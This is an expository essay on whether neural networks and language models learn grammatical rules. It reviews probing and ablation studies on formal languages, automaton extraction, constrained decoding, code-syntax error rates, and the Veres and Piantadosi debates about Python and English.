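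A better test is to keep deleting directions until no linear probe does better than chance, and then compare the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. One pretrained network had lost only 0.02% of its accuracy on odd and even when Jiang deleted a single direction. It lost almost all of it when he deleted the whole set. For two pretrained networks, the full deletion removed 71% and 89% of their accuracy, compared with under 3% for random directions. These networks clearly did use what the probes had found. (The method only removes information that a linear probe can read, so it could miss a variable stored in a more complicated form.)

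Replacing a variable can be more informative than deleting it. Suppose a network works like the two-state automaton for odd and even. If we copy in the activations for "odd" at a point where the answer should be "even", all its later answers should be reversed. The same test for a grammar would replace the activations for one type of open bracket with those for another and check whether the network then closes the new type. But getting the expected result may not show how the network normally works. Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which such a change had the expected effect through a pathway that was normally dormant.

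### A parser's table

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for a parsing algorithm inside the networks that they had trained on ambiguous strings of digits. Three of the rules shown earlier, and an extra one that joins a 9 and an 8 into a higher-level symbol called T, are enough for an example:

```
8 → 1 2      8 → 3 3 1      9 → 3 3      T → 9 8
```

To parse 3312, dynamic programming fills in a table, starting with the shortest stretches:

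| Stretch | Possible symbol | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 9 | 9 → 3 3 |
| 31 | None | |
| 12 | 8 | 8 → 1 2 |
| 331 | 8 | 8 → 3 3 1 |
| 312 | None | |
| 3312 | T | 33 can be a 9 and 12 can be an 8 |

The 8 that covers 331 can't be part of a complete parse, because no rule can use the remaining 2. The parser analyses each stretch only once and reuses the result when analysing longer stretches. This saves a lot of work, since a string of 250 digits has about 31,000 stretches.

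A network that parsed this way would have to store the symbols it had found and retrieve them at the right moment. When it reached the final 2 and recognised an 8, it would need to look back at the second 3, where the 9 ended.

*Physics of Language Models* reports evidence of both. Linear probes tried to identify the auxiliary symbol above each digit at five levels of the parse tree. These are the results for the hardest grammar:

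| Level of the tree | Original GPT-2 | Relative attention | Uniform averages | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (just above the digits) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| 5 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 50% |
| 4 | 94% | 95% | 96% | 45% |
| 3 | 88% | 93% | 93% | 59% |
| 2 (just below the top) | 86% | 94% | 94% | 69% |

The probe scored lower on a network with random weights (last column), so the trained networks' scores aren't just due to the probe. Each probe could use activations from the whole string, including later digits. It needed those later digits because 33 could be either a 9 or the start of an 8. But when Allen-Zhu and Li restricted the probe to activations at or next to the last digit of a phrase, it could still identify that phrase's symbol accurately. That is where a parser reading from left to right could first store the symbol.

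For retrieval, the networks' attention depended mainly on distance. After Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the average attention for each distance, the remaining attention was strongest from the end of one phrase to the end of the nearest earlier phrase, as from the 2 back to the second 3 in 3312. They conclude that the networks largely mimic dynamic programming, but they don't claim to have identified a particular version of the algorithm, since the dynamic programming table can be filled in a huge number of orders.

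The storage result is convincing, but the retrieval result is less so. The network with uniform averages can't retrieve symbols this way, yet its symbols were just as easy to read as those in the network with relative attention. So a network can learn to represent the symbols without this kind of retrieval. The evidence is also correlational, because Allen-Zhu and Li measured the stored symbols and attention patterns without changing them to see whether the output changed as the grammar predicts.

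They also probed only for symbols in the correct tree. A parser has to consider wrong analyses too, such as the 8 over 331, until the rest of the string rules them out. Finding traces of those rejected analyses would be better evidence of parsing.

### Brackets without pairing

In 2023 Kaiyue Wen and colleagues gave a strong reason to be cautious about interpreting attention patterns. They studied transformers on brackets that nest only to a fixed depth, and proved that the attention in one layer can be almost random while the network still gives correct answers. Their experiments showed that ordinary training also leads to very different attention patterns, even with tight restrictions on the network's design.

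It is easy to see how a network could track brackets without pairing them. Suppose its first layer works out the depth of each bracket. Each opening bracket then adds a marker for its type and depth, and each closing bracket subtracts the same marker:

```
Symbol     Change                          Total
(          add "round, depth 1"            round 1
[          add "square, depth 2"           round 1, square 2
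]          subtract "square, depth 2"      round 1
{          add "curly, depth 2"            round 1, curly 2
```

After the last symbol, the total shows that a curly bracket is open inside a round one, so `}` has to come before `)`. The next layer can calculate this total by paying equal attention to every earlier symbol. Someone who looked for a component that links each closing bracket to its partner would find none, and might conclude that the network had no stack. But the total contains everything that a stack would. (It does need a separate marker for each depth, so a network with markers for ten levels would fail at the eleventh.)

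Wen's results show that a single component can mislead us about what the whole network does, but they don't show that networks lack grammars. Finding a tidy pattern is weak evidence for a mechanism unless changing the pattern has the expected effect, and failing to find one is only weak evidence that the mechanism is absent.

### Transformers that could parse

If a transformer of realistic size couldn't parse at all, there would be little point in looking for a parser inside one. In *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) examined whether such parsing is possible for models like BERT, which learn to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Their answer uses the inside-outside algorithm, which extends the parser's table to probabilities.

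Take an ambiguous grammar for subtraction with the rules E → E - E and E → N, each with probability one half. It gives 7-3-2 two trees, and we want the probability that 7-3 forms a phrase. (The probabilities of the particular digits cancel out, so we can ignore them.)

```
Inside:    E becomes 7-3            (1/2)^3 = 1/8
Outside:   the top E becomes E-2    (1/2)^2 = 1/4
Product:   7-3-2 with 7-3 as a phrase         1/32
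Total:     7-3-2 with either tree             1/16
```

The answer is 1/32 divided by 1/16, or one half. The algorithm repeats this calculation for every stretch and every auxiliary symbol. It computes the inside probabilities from the shortest stretches to the longest, and the outside probabilities in the opposite order.

Zhao and colleagues designed a transformer that carries out these steps exactly. For 25-word sentences and a grammar derived from the Penn Treebank, it would have to be enormous, so they also designed an approximate version. It ignores rare auxiliary symbols and compresses the rest:

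| Network | Layers | Attention heads per layer | Numbers stored per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact algorithm | 50 | 1,600 | 80,000 |
| Approximate algorithm | 50 | 15 | 1,000 |
| BERT | 12 | 12 | 768 |

An attention head is one of the parallel units that draw on other words. The approximate version scored 71 on a standard measure of agreement with hand-drawn trees, compared with 79 for the exact algorithm and under 40 for a simple rule that always branches to the right. But it has about four times as many layers as BERT, so the result doesn't show that BERT could run the algorithm in this form.

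Zhao and colleagues also proved that the inside-outside algorithm achieves the lowest possible loss at filling in hidden words when a probabilistic grammar generates the text. Training to reduce this loss could therefore favour the algorithm, but any other method that arrived at the same probabilities would have the same loss. Probes of trained networks recovered approximate parse trees and some of the algorithm's probabilities, which is evidence that the networks do something similar. Zhao and colleagues ran these probes on artificial text generated from a grammar because Maudslay and Cotterell had found that probes for English syntax did much worse on grammatical nonsense, so the earlier probes may have been relying partly on meaning.

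Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, construct a transformer that predicts the next word. Its number of layers grows in proportion to the number of levels in the grammar, and each auxiliary symbol has its own place in the activations. Its attention depends only on position, which helps to explain how Allen-Zhu and Li's uniform network could do so well. But the theorem excludes recursion and requires all the rules for a symbol to have the same length, so it doesn't cover a grammar in which the symbol 8 can become either 1 2 or 3 3 1. Like the inside-outside construction, this one shows what a transformer can represent, but training might produce a different solution.

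### Rules learned from statistics

Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, describe how a learner could use statistics to learn a grammar. This addresses a common objection, that networks learn only statistics and not grammar. Their grammars have randomly chosen rules that replace each symbol with two or three others. The learner receives strings, each labelled with the symbol at the top of its derivation tree, and has to predict that symbol for new strings.

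Suppose the top symbol is X or Y, and an auxiliary symbol P occurs mostly in strings under X. If P can become either ab or cd, both pairs will be more common under X, and to the same degree, even though they have no symbols in common. A pair such as bc, which appears only when two phrases happen to be next to each other, will have a weaker connection with X. The learner can therefore do the following:

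1. Measure how strongly each pair of neighbouring symbols goes with each top symbol.
2. Discard pairs with a weak connection, and group the rest by the pattern of their connections.
3. Treat each group as a new symbol, so that ab and cd both count as P.
4. Repeat with pairs of the new symbols until it reaches the top.

Triples work similarly, after the learner subtracts the effect of the pairs inside them. Parley and colleagues proved that this method recovers the rules when there are enough symbols and the correlations are known exactly. They also calculated how many strings the learner needs to measure the correlations reliably. In one set of three-level grammars, the strings needed should grow as the fifth power of the number of symbols per level, so doubling the symbols requires 32 times as many strings. In a less ambiguous set, they should grow only as the square.

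Convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring inputs layer by layer, matched both predictions. Transformers matched the second, and Parley and colleagues don't report testing them on the first. The amount of data a network needs is indirect evidence about its mechanism because, according to the paper, a learner that doesn't reconstruct the tree would need far more. The claim that networks use the same mechanism as the algorithm is still a conjecture. The experiments also differ from language modelling, since the networks received the top symbol as a label and no rule was recursive.

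In this account, the learner works out the rules from surface statistics and then applies them to new strings. Learning from statistics is therefore compatible with mechanism match, which supports the earlier objection to Veres that a network can start without rules and still acquire them. But it doesn't follow that a model trained on GitHub has done this for Python.

Training conditions may also affect which algorithm a network acquires. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, trained transformers to predict the next symbol in pairs of artificial languages with the same higher-level rules. They compared the activations with two algorithms that both make optimal predictions. One passes information up the tree and then down again, which takes seven steps for a four-level grammar. The other replaces the downward steps with a single one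 and takes five. Which algorithm the transformers resembled depended on how much data they had and how often a sentence mixed the two languages. The match was approximate, and Doshi and colleagues chose one setting of the longer algorithm partly because it fit better. So even for one grammar and one type of network, there may be more than one way to have learned the rules.

### Tracking an uncertain source

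A parser that has read only 33 can't yet determine which rule produced it, so the best it can do is keep a probability for each possibility. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers do this for simple sources with hidden states.

One of their illustrations is a source that repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random bit. A reader who doesn't know where the cycle began has to work it out from the symbols. If the first symbol is 1, it is either the fixed 1 or a random bit that happened to be 1. The first explanation is twice as likely, so the reader should give a probability of 2/3 to the random bit coming next. The table continues the calculation:

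| Symbols so far | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random bit | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last two rows have the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for the one after it. That later symbol is certain to be 0 after the beginning 0, 1, but has a 1/4 chance of being 0 after 1, 0. A model that represented only its next prediction would represent the two beginnings identically.

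Shai and colleagues trained transformers on other sources and used linear regression to look for these probabilities in the activations. For a source with three hidden states, the correct probabilities form a fractal when plotted, and the same shape appeared in the activations. It didn't appear when they shuffled which probabilities went with which string, so the regression alone wasn't producing the shape.

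Another source produces two random bits and then a third bit that shows whether they differ. It has 36 distinct sets of probabilities, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the transformer's representations closely matched distances between the correct probabilities (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect), but matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (0.31). Finding this structure required combining the activations from all the layers. That makes sense, because the final layer only has to support the next prediction, while later positions can still draw on the earlier layers.

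These transformers had learned more about the source than their training objective directly required. But they represent a reader's uncertainty about the source rather than its actual state, so a search for one definite grammatical state at each symbol might miss this representation. The regression is a kind of probe, so it doesn't establish that the network uses these probabilities. The sources are also finite-state, so the results don't involve nesting.

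### Extracting an automaton

Another approach is to look for a small machine, or automaton, that behaves like the network. In 2018, Gail Weiss and colleagues did this for recurrent networks using L*, an algorithm Angluin published in 1987. L* builds an automaton by checking whether chosen strings are valid. It keeps a list of string beginnings, one for each state found so far, and a list of string endings that distinguish the states.

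For the language of strings with an even number of 1s, the algorithm starts with only the empty string in its lists of beginnings and endings. The network accepts the empty string but rejects 1, so the beginning 1 must lead to a second state. The network then accepts 0 and 11 and rejects 10, so 0 and 11 appear to lead to the first state and 10 to the second. The algorithm proposes a two-state automaton and compares it with the network on further strings. If the two disagree on a string, the algorithm uses it to find a new beginning and ending, which split one of the states in two.

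Weiss and colleagues also used the recurrent network's internal states to search for disagreements. Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade (2026), in *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models*, need only the network's outputs. Their method applies a rule that discards unlikely next symbols and treats the rest as allowed. The learner can therefore refute guesses that are too large, which it could not do in Gold's game. If the true language contains only strings of 1s, for example, the network's predictions immediately show that 0 is not allowed. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that a learner can tell any two different regular languages apart this way using only valid strings.

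They applied the method to transformers trained on eleven regular languages and could usually recover the right automaton from a modest number of strings. When a transformer had learned a language imperfectly, as with odd and even, the extracted automaton helped find strings the transformer got wrong. This makes the method a good test of set match for regular languages. However, its guarantee covers only the strings the model is likely to produce, so it can miss rare errors.

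An automaton that reproduces a network's behaviour fits the network, in Quine's sense, but may not describe how it works. An LSTM that switches between two states and a transformer that counts the 1s and converts the total to odd or even can both yield the same two-state automaton. Internal tests could distinguish them. A probe should distinguish a total of 50 from a total of 52 in the transformer, but not in a network with only two states. Experimenters could then change the transformer's stored total. If the transformer uses that total, adding one should reverse its output and adding two should leave it unchanged.

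## Language models that write real code

Researchers have the grammar, the training strings and every activation for a small transformer trained on an artificial language, but usually only the grammar for the commercial models that write Python. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) use the number of public projects that use a language to estimate how much of it a closed model has seen, because outsiders can't inspect the model's training data.

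Ordinary code is also easy to predict. In 2012 Abram Hindle and colleagues tested n-gram models, which guess the next word from the last few, on large collections of software. Code was much more repetitive than English, and the models predicted it much better even though they contain no grammar. This predictability gives a network that relies on surface statistics a better chance of writing valid code, so valid code is weaker evidence that a network has learned the grammar.

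Predictability alone doesn't explain how a model can write a long valid program. If each token had an independent 99.9% chance of being legal, only 37% of 1,000-token programs would be valid. A model that writes long valid programs must somehow be keeping track of open brackets and blocks, or reusing large pieces of programs it has seen.

### How often models still break the grammar

In 2021, about 3% of GPT-Neo's solutions to introductory problems had syntax errors. In *Holistic Evaluation of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Code Generation*, Zhang and Kothari (2025) tested six newer models on 944 problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming, and submitted one solution per model to each problem in each of five languages. None of the Python or JavaScript solutions had compile-time errors, which in their classification include missing brackets and undeclared variables. The Go solutions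 had more of these errors, especially those by Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama-3.3.

Finding no errors in 5,664 Python solutions means the true rate on problems like these is probably below 1 in 1,900. But the zero may be partly due to how the website sorts errors. Python and JavaScript have no separate compilation step, so a syntax error can show up as a runtime error. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) left out interpreted languages because different kinds of failure often end up in that category.

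The study covered four compiled languages, using programming-contest problems and seven models, most of them fairly small. It reports how many programs failed to compile, but not their share of the total. The last column is a rough estimate of that share, assuming that every model wrote five programs per problem with each of two prompts. The estimate is a range because, with one of the prompts, models could try up to two more times after a failure.

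| Language | Programs that didn't compile | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 6,996 | 3–6% |
| C++ | 9,953 | 4–9% |
| C | 12,304 | 5–11% |
| Rust | 23,416 | 10–20% |

Many of these programs were probably grammatical. Common mistakes included undeclared variables, missing imports and mismatched types, all of which can occur in a grammatical program. Rust's compiler also enforces strict rules about which part of a program may use a piece of memory. Nogueira and colleagues dropped "syntax error" and "missing delimiters" as separate categories, so we can't tell from their figures how many programs broke the grammar.

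Some models still make grammatical errors when they write code. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) tested three models on changes to open-source projects. Two of them made 40 and 45 errors of a kind that includes missing curly braces and a `case` outside a `switch`, about a quarter of the issues in their code. The third, Qwen3-Coder, made only one, but it returned empty or partial code for 44 of the changes. A model that writes less code has fewer chances to break the grammar, and even an empty file is grammatical in Python.

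A program that fails to compile may still be grammatical in another language. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026), the second most common error, after syntax errors, was writing in the wrong language, usually Python. Such a failure is no evidence that the model lacks either language's grammar.

### When the decoder keeps the code valid

Valid output may also owe little to the model. Many systems use constrained decoding, which enforces a grammar while the model writes:

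1. The model gives a probability to every possible next token.
2. A parser that has the grammar and the text so far works out which tokens could still lead to a valid string.
3. The decoder sets the probability of all other tokens to zero (this is called masking) and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1.
4. The decoder picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes the parser's role in constrained decoding and notes that the method works with any model that generates one token at a time, as long as the decoder has access to the model's probabilities. The model doesn't need to have learned the grammar.

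The one-symbol-window model shows how much a mask can hide. By itself, this model writes valid a^n b^n strings only a third of the time, because it can't count. Here are its probabilities with and without a mask:

| String | No mask | With a mask | No mask, invalid strings thrown away |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| aabb | 1/16 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| aaabbb | 1/64 | 1/8 | 3/64 |
| All invalid strings | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

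With the mask, the model produces the same strings as the fair-coin source, with the same probabilities. The only choice in this language is when to stop writing a's, which the window model already gets right, and the parser does all the counting. Someone who saw only the output would therefore find a perfect match to the distribution, even though the network has not learned the grammar.

The match with the source is a coincidence, and masking usually distorts a model's probabilities. *AdapTrack* (2025) gives the usual standard, under which a result is undistorted if any two valid strings keep the ratio of probabilities the model gave them. In the table's last column, which meets this standard, ab is four times as likely as aabb, but the masked model makes it only twice as likely.

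The distortion arises because the mask checks only whether a token is legal. After the first a, the window model gives a and b equal probabilities, and both are legal. But the model has a 1/2 chance of finishing the string correctly without help if it writes b, and only a 1/6 chance if it writes another a. An undistorted decoder would therefore choose b three times as often as a. To do so, it would need the total probability of all valid completions after each token, which *GrammarRL* (2026) calls generally impractical to compute.

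Masking invalid symbols can greatly change a string's probability. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with binary strings of length five, where a string that starts with 0 must continue with 0s. The model assigns equal probability to each of the 17 valid strings. But it also assigns equal probability to 0 and 1 as the first symbol, and after a 0 the mask allows only 0s. So 00000 gets a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/17.

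In 2024, Kanghee Park and colleagues proposed a remedy called grammar-aligned decoding. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) describes the method as approaching the undistorted probabilities in the long run. This makes the output more faithful to the model, but the grammar still comes from outside the model.

A tester with access to the probabilities can measure how much the mask contributes by adding up the probability of the legal tokens before masking. In a toy example in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), this total was always below 53% and close to zero for the first few tokens. If a model had learned the format and was using it, the total would be close to 100% throughout. Some low totals result from tokenization instead. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) notes that a model's tokens don't line up with the grammar's symbols, so a mask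 can force the model to spell out valid text in an unusual way.

Masking can also fail outright when a decoder combines it with other common restrictions. In *A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models*, Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco (2026) prompted GPT-2 for a number between 0 and 1, kept only the 200 most likely tokens at each step, and masked any that didn't fit the format. Generation had about a 43% probability of reaching a point where none of the 200 tokens was legal. The decoder can solve this by going back a step and banning the token that led there, which changes the probabilities of the strings the model can produce but not which strings it can produce.

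Their experiments also show that valid output may cover very little of a language. They asked a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 for a number between 0 and 1 in scientific notation. With the default settings, which discard unlikely tokens, it wrote 1.23e-1 in all 3,000 attempts. If no tokens are discarded, every number in the format is possible, because a network never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. So the same network can be limited to one string or able to produce infinitely many, depending on the sampling settings.

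Compilers can also hide a model's errors. Many coding tools let a model compile its program, read the error message and try again. If the tool returns only programs that compile, their validity is weak evidence that the model's first attempts were valid. Repairing a program does take some skill, and *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* found that the benefit of a compiler depends on how well the model can interpret its messages. For a syntax error, the message identifies the faulty line.

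### Familiar symbols with new meanings

One way to separate rules from habit is to change a familiar language and explain the change. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, did this with Python's built-in functions. Python allows a program to swap two names:

```
min, max = max, min

def spread(numbers):
    "Largest number minus smallest"
    return min(numbers) - max(numbers)        correct after the swap
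    return max(numbers) - min(numbers)        correct only without the swap
```

"The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail" tested models on 1,000 Python functions from GitHub, each placed after a statement that swaps the names of two built-in functions. It compared the probabilities that models gave to the correct and incorrect versions of the code. Every model preferred the incorrect version every time, and in some families, including the original GPT-3 models, the preference got stronger as the models got larger. Chat models were asked to choose the correct version from the two. Anthropic's models chose correctly between 10% and 18% of the time, and OpenAI's less than 4% of the time.

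Python's parser accepts both versions, so the failure concerns meaning, not grammar. Still, these models followed common usage when it conflicted with an explicit statement a few lines earlier, as we would expect of a network that relies on surface statistics.

Those models were early, and later results are more mixed. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote formal rules for a small language similar to C. They gave the model these rules and a program in the prompt, and it had to predict the final value of every variable. In one condition, familiar operators swapped meanings, so that `+` meant subtraction and `2+2` equaled 0. In another, symbols from an ancient Caucasian script replaced the operators and keywords.

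These are the percentages of programs that models got right. The short programs had a median length of 19 lines and came from people's solutions to coding problems. The long ones had a median length of almost 800 lines and came from a random program generator.

| Model | Programs | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, reasoning in writing | Short | 77 | 8 | 56 |
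| o3-mini | Short | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini | Short | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Short | 100 | 97 | 94 |
| GPT-5-mini | Long | 51 | 14 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Long | 69 | 26 | 49 |

On short programs, most models did much better with unknown symbols than with swapped ones. They could evidently apply an unfamiliar rule when no familiar meaning conflicted with it. In a separate test, most models matched the formal rules to English descriptions almost perfectly, so they weren't just confused by the notation.

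Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on short programs don't fit the paper's title. It followed the swapped rules 97% of the time, which is good evidence that it uses rules, although these rules are about meaning rather than grammar. On long programs it got 31% wrong even with the usual meanings, which looks like trouble carrying out a long computation.

Length doesn't explain everything, however. If swapping the operators added the same small risk of error at every step, a score of 97% on short programs (median 20 steps) would become about 75% on long ones (median 190 steps), which is 0.97 to the power of 9.5. Multiplying this by the 69% for the usual meanings gives 52%, but the actual score was 26%. The estimate is crude because it uses medians, but it suggests that the old meanings interfere more as the program gets longer.

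In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the long computation from the task. The model only had to predict whether a program would run without an error and, if not, which rule it broke. Open coding models still did especially badly when symbols had changed meanings, and they got worse as programs became more complex.

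This test includes several kinds of errors. The grammar in the prompt allows `break` wherever a statement can go, but a separate rule makes it an error outside a loop, so the model can spot that error without calculating anything. Division by zero can be harder to spot because a variable may become zero only after several steps, so the model may have to work through part of the program. A low score could therefore mean that the model failed to apply the rules or that it failed to keep track of the variables.

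### Languages that models have rarely seen

People invent esoteric programming languages as jokes or puzzles. Sharma and Chopra tested five models on 80 problems in five of these languages, as well as in Python and JavaScript. Each language can in principle express a solution to every problem, and the prompt included the language's full documentation. The table gives the best result by any model, first from the documentation alone and then with up to five attempts and an interpreter's feedback after each. The last column describes the errors that GPT-5.4, one of the five models, made on its first attempts.

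| Language | Public projects on GitHub | Documentation only | With interpreter | Main type of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% | Not reported | None |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 6.2% | Wrong output |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 0% | Syntax |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 6.2% | 11.2% | Wrong output |
| Unlambda | 25 | 0% | 1.2% | Syntax |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 2.5% | Syntax |

In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, between 70% and 100% of GPT-5.4's programs failed before they could run. In Shakespeare, for example, where programs look like plays, the model often let characters speak without introducing them first. The model wrote Python fluently but often failed to apply these languages' syntax from a description, which suggests that its fluency in Python depends heavily on having seen a lot of Python.

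Sharma and Chopra attribute the two types of error to how scarce each language is, but their own counts don't quite support this. Whitespace has more public projects than Befunge-98, yet no model solved any problem in Whitespace. Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, a format that is probably harder for a language model regardless of its training data.

Brainfuck has eight commands, and its only syntax rule is that square brackets must match. Even so, 15% to 20% of GPT-5.4's failures in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 were syntax errors. In Brainfuck these should nearly all be unmatched brackets, which the model would rarely leave in Python. Its ability to match brackets may depend on the code being familiar, or some programs may have hit the 32,000-token limit before closing their brackets.

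Most of the model's Brainfuck programs were valid but did the wrong thing. These were errors of meaning and also of computation, because even a simple task takes many tiny steps in Brainfuck. People find these languages hard too, so not all of the gap between 100% and 11% should count as evidence that models lack something programmers have. Feedback from the interpreter helped a little, raising the number of Befunge-98 problems GPT-5.4 solved from two to nine, all of them from the easiest group.

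### Grammars in the prompt

A fair version of Veres's assignment-expression test would put the rules of a new or invented grammar in the prompt.

*Grammar Prompting for Domain-Specific Language Generation with Large Language Models* (2023) explains why giving a model a grammar in its prompt might work. A model may never have seen a specialised language, but it has probably seen the notation for grammars in textbooks. In preliminary experiments, however, adding the full grammar to a prompt that already had examples didn't improve the results. According to *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025), the 2023 paper's method has the model first predict a grammar for the task and then use it to guide the output.

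Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RELIC*, removed the examples, so that a model had only the rules to go on. They generated 200 random grammars with up to 500 rules for combining auxiliary symbols, and asked models whether each grammar could produce a given string of up to 50 symbols. In one case, the rules that mattered were these:

```
S   → NT5 NT2      NT5 → NT0 NT5      NT5 → t23
NT0 → t30          NT0 → t24          NT2 → t4
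```

The string was t30 t24 t24 t23 t4. GPT-4.1-mini worked out that it could use NT5 → NT0 NT5 three times to get t30, t24 and t24, finish that part with t23, and get t4 from NT2. The model was using rules in the full sense, including a recursive rule from a grammar it had almost certainly never seen before.

These successes were mostly limited to small grammars and short strings. Over the whole test, o3 scored 70%, GPT-4.1-mini 63%, o4-mini 59% and GPT-4.1 54%, while guessing would score 50%. Accuracy fell most steeply as strings grew from about 5 to 15 symbols, and no model beat chance on grammars with close to 500 combining rules. The invalid strings were random sequences rather than near-misses such as aab, which might have lowered scores further.

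The work of parsing grows quickly with the length of the string and the number of rules. For each stretch of the string, a simple parser tries every way to cut it in two and checks each combining rule. For a string of five symbols and a grammar of 20 rules, that takes at most 400 checks. For 50 symbols and 500 rules, it takes up to 10 million. No model could write out that many checks, so a model that fails on the largest problems has failed to carry out a long computation and may still have understood the rules.

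The length limit doesn't fully explain the models' failures. Their answers peaked at about a tenth of the limit and then got shorter as the strings got longer, although the correct method would have needed more text. Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the written reasoning of the GPT-4.1 models. As strings got longer, these models more often stopped looking for a derivation and guessed from features such as the string's length. In one answer, the model rejected a string for lacking a symbol that wasn't in the grammar.

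All these models date from spring 2025 or earlier and had to answer in text. Newer models may manage larger grammars, and a coding model with a Python interpreter could turn the rules into a short parser and run it on the string. This would show that the model can read a new grammar and use it correctly, while the interpreter does the long computation. Similarly, a programmer who isn't sure whether a line with `:=` is legal can run it to find out.

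## From Python to English

Veres discusses Python mainly to make a point about English. He argues that a network can write Python without Python's rules, so a network's success with English can't show that English has no rules. He disputes, among others, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who called the success of machine translation "the final nail in the coffin of symbolic AI".

Veres expects his argument to outlast most criticisms of neural networks. Critics have often pointed to tasks that networks couldn't do, and better networks later did them. His argument relies on what networks can do, so better networks don't weaken it.

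### A written grammar and a hypothesis

The argument counts against Hinton's claim. Networks do well at Python, which has a grammar, and at finding pedestrians in photographs. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, quote Hinton as saying that if there were simple rules for finding pedestrians, engineers would have solved the problem ages ago. Since networks succeed at both tasks, their success with English is little evidence for or against a grammar of English.

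Veres later goes further and suggests that the brain probably contains systems of symbols and rules, which networks imitate. The comparison with Python doesn't support this. The grammars of Python and English look alike when written down partly because John Backus, who worked on early programming languages at IBM, borrowed from Chomsky when he designed a notation for those languages. But Python's designers decided which strings are legal, so no study of programmers could show that they were wrong.

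A grammar of English is a hypothesis about what speakers know, and studies of speakers can refute it. Müller (2025) gives an example in *Large Language Models*. Chomsky's early grammars used transformations, which turn one structure into another, and some researchers predicted that sentences with more transformations would be harder to process. By 1974, experiments had refuted this prediction.

Python's definition also doesn't specify what happens in a programmer's head. Even if English had an official grammar as exact as Python's, that grammar might, in Quine's terms, fit speakers' behavior without guiding it.

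A more damaging difference is that we can read Python's grammar, whereas much of the case for a mental grammar of English was that nothing else seemed able to explain how people handle endless new sentences. A network that handled such sentences without a grammar would weaken that case, but it would give us no reason to doubt that Python has a grammar.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that we start at even odds on whether speakers have rules. We think a speaker with rules is certain to master English and one without them has a 5% chance. Since people do master English, the odds become 20 to 1 in favour of rules. If we then decide, because of what networks can do, that the 5% should have been 50%, the odds fall to 2 to 1. Rules are still more likely, but the argument for them is much weaker. Veres's indirect proof doesn't prevent this, because it only blocks the claim that success is evidence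 *against* rules.

Whether the odds should really fall depends on whether the networks lack rules, and on whether they learn under conditions like a child's.

### Piantadosi and his critics

In *Modelling Language*, Grindrod (2024) summarises Steven Piantadosi's 2023 argument that the success of language models justifies rejecting generative linguistics, the tradition that Chomsky founded. Piantadosi regards the models as linguistic theories because they are precise, make predictions and fit well with neuroscience and psychology.

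The most serious part of Piantadosi's case is about learning. Generative linguists have argued that children hear too little language to work out its grammar unless they are born with constraints on what the grammar can be, which Chomsky called universal grammar. Piantadosi answers that networks learn grammar without these constraints.

But networks learn from far more language than children do. Müller notes that Piantadosi himself puts the difference at a factor of at least a few thousand. So someone can accept everything that large models have done and still think that children need built-in constraints to learn from little data.

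*Not-So-Strange Love* (McCoy, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which McCoy and his colleagues first trained a network on many artificial languages whose syllables followed a generative theory. The network could then learn the syllable patterns of a new language from 100 examples, whereas standard networks needed 20,000. It also handled words longer than any it had seen. Built-in structure can evidently make up for a lack of data, but the experiment doesn't establish that children have such structure.

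Kodner, Payne and Heinz replied to Piantadosi in 2023, as did Katzir. According to *On the Compatibility of Generative AI and Generative Linguistics* (Portelance and Jasbi, 2025), both replies object that language models can't distinguish grammatical sentences from likely ones. Chomsky's classic example is "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical although nobody would normally say it. The same words in reverse order are just as unlikely but ungrammatical.

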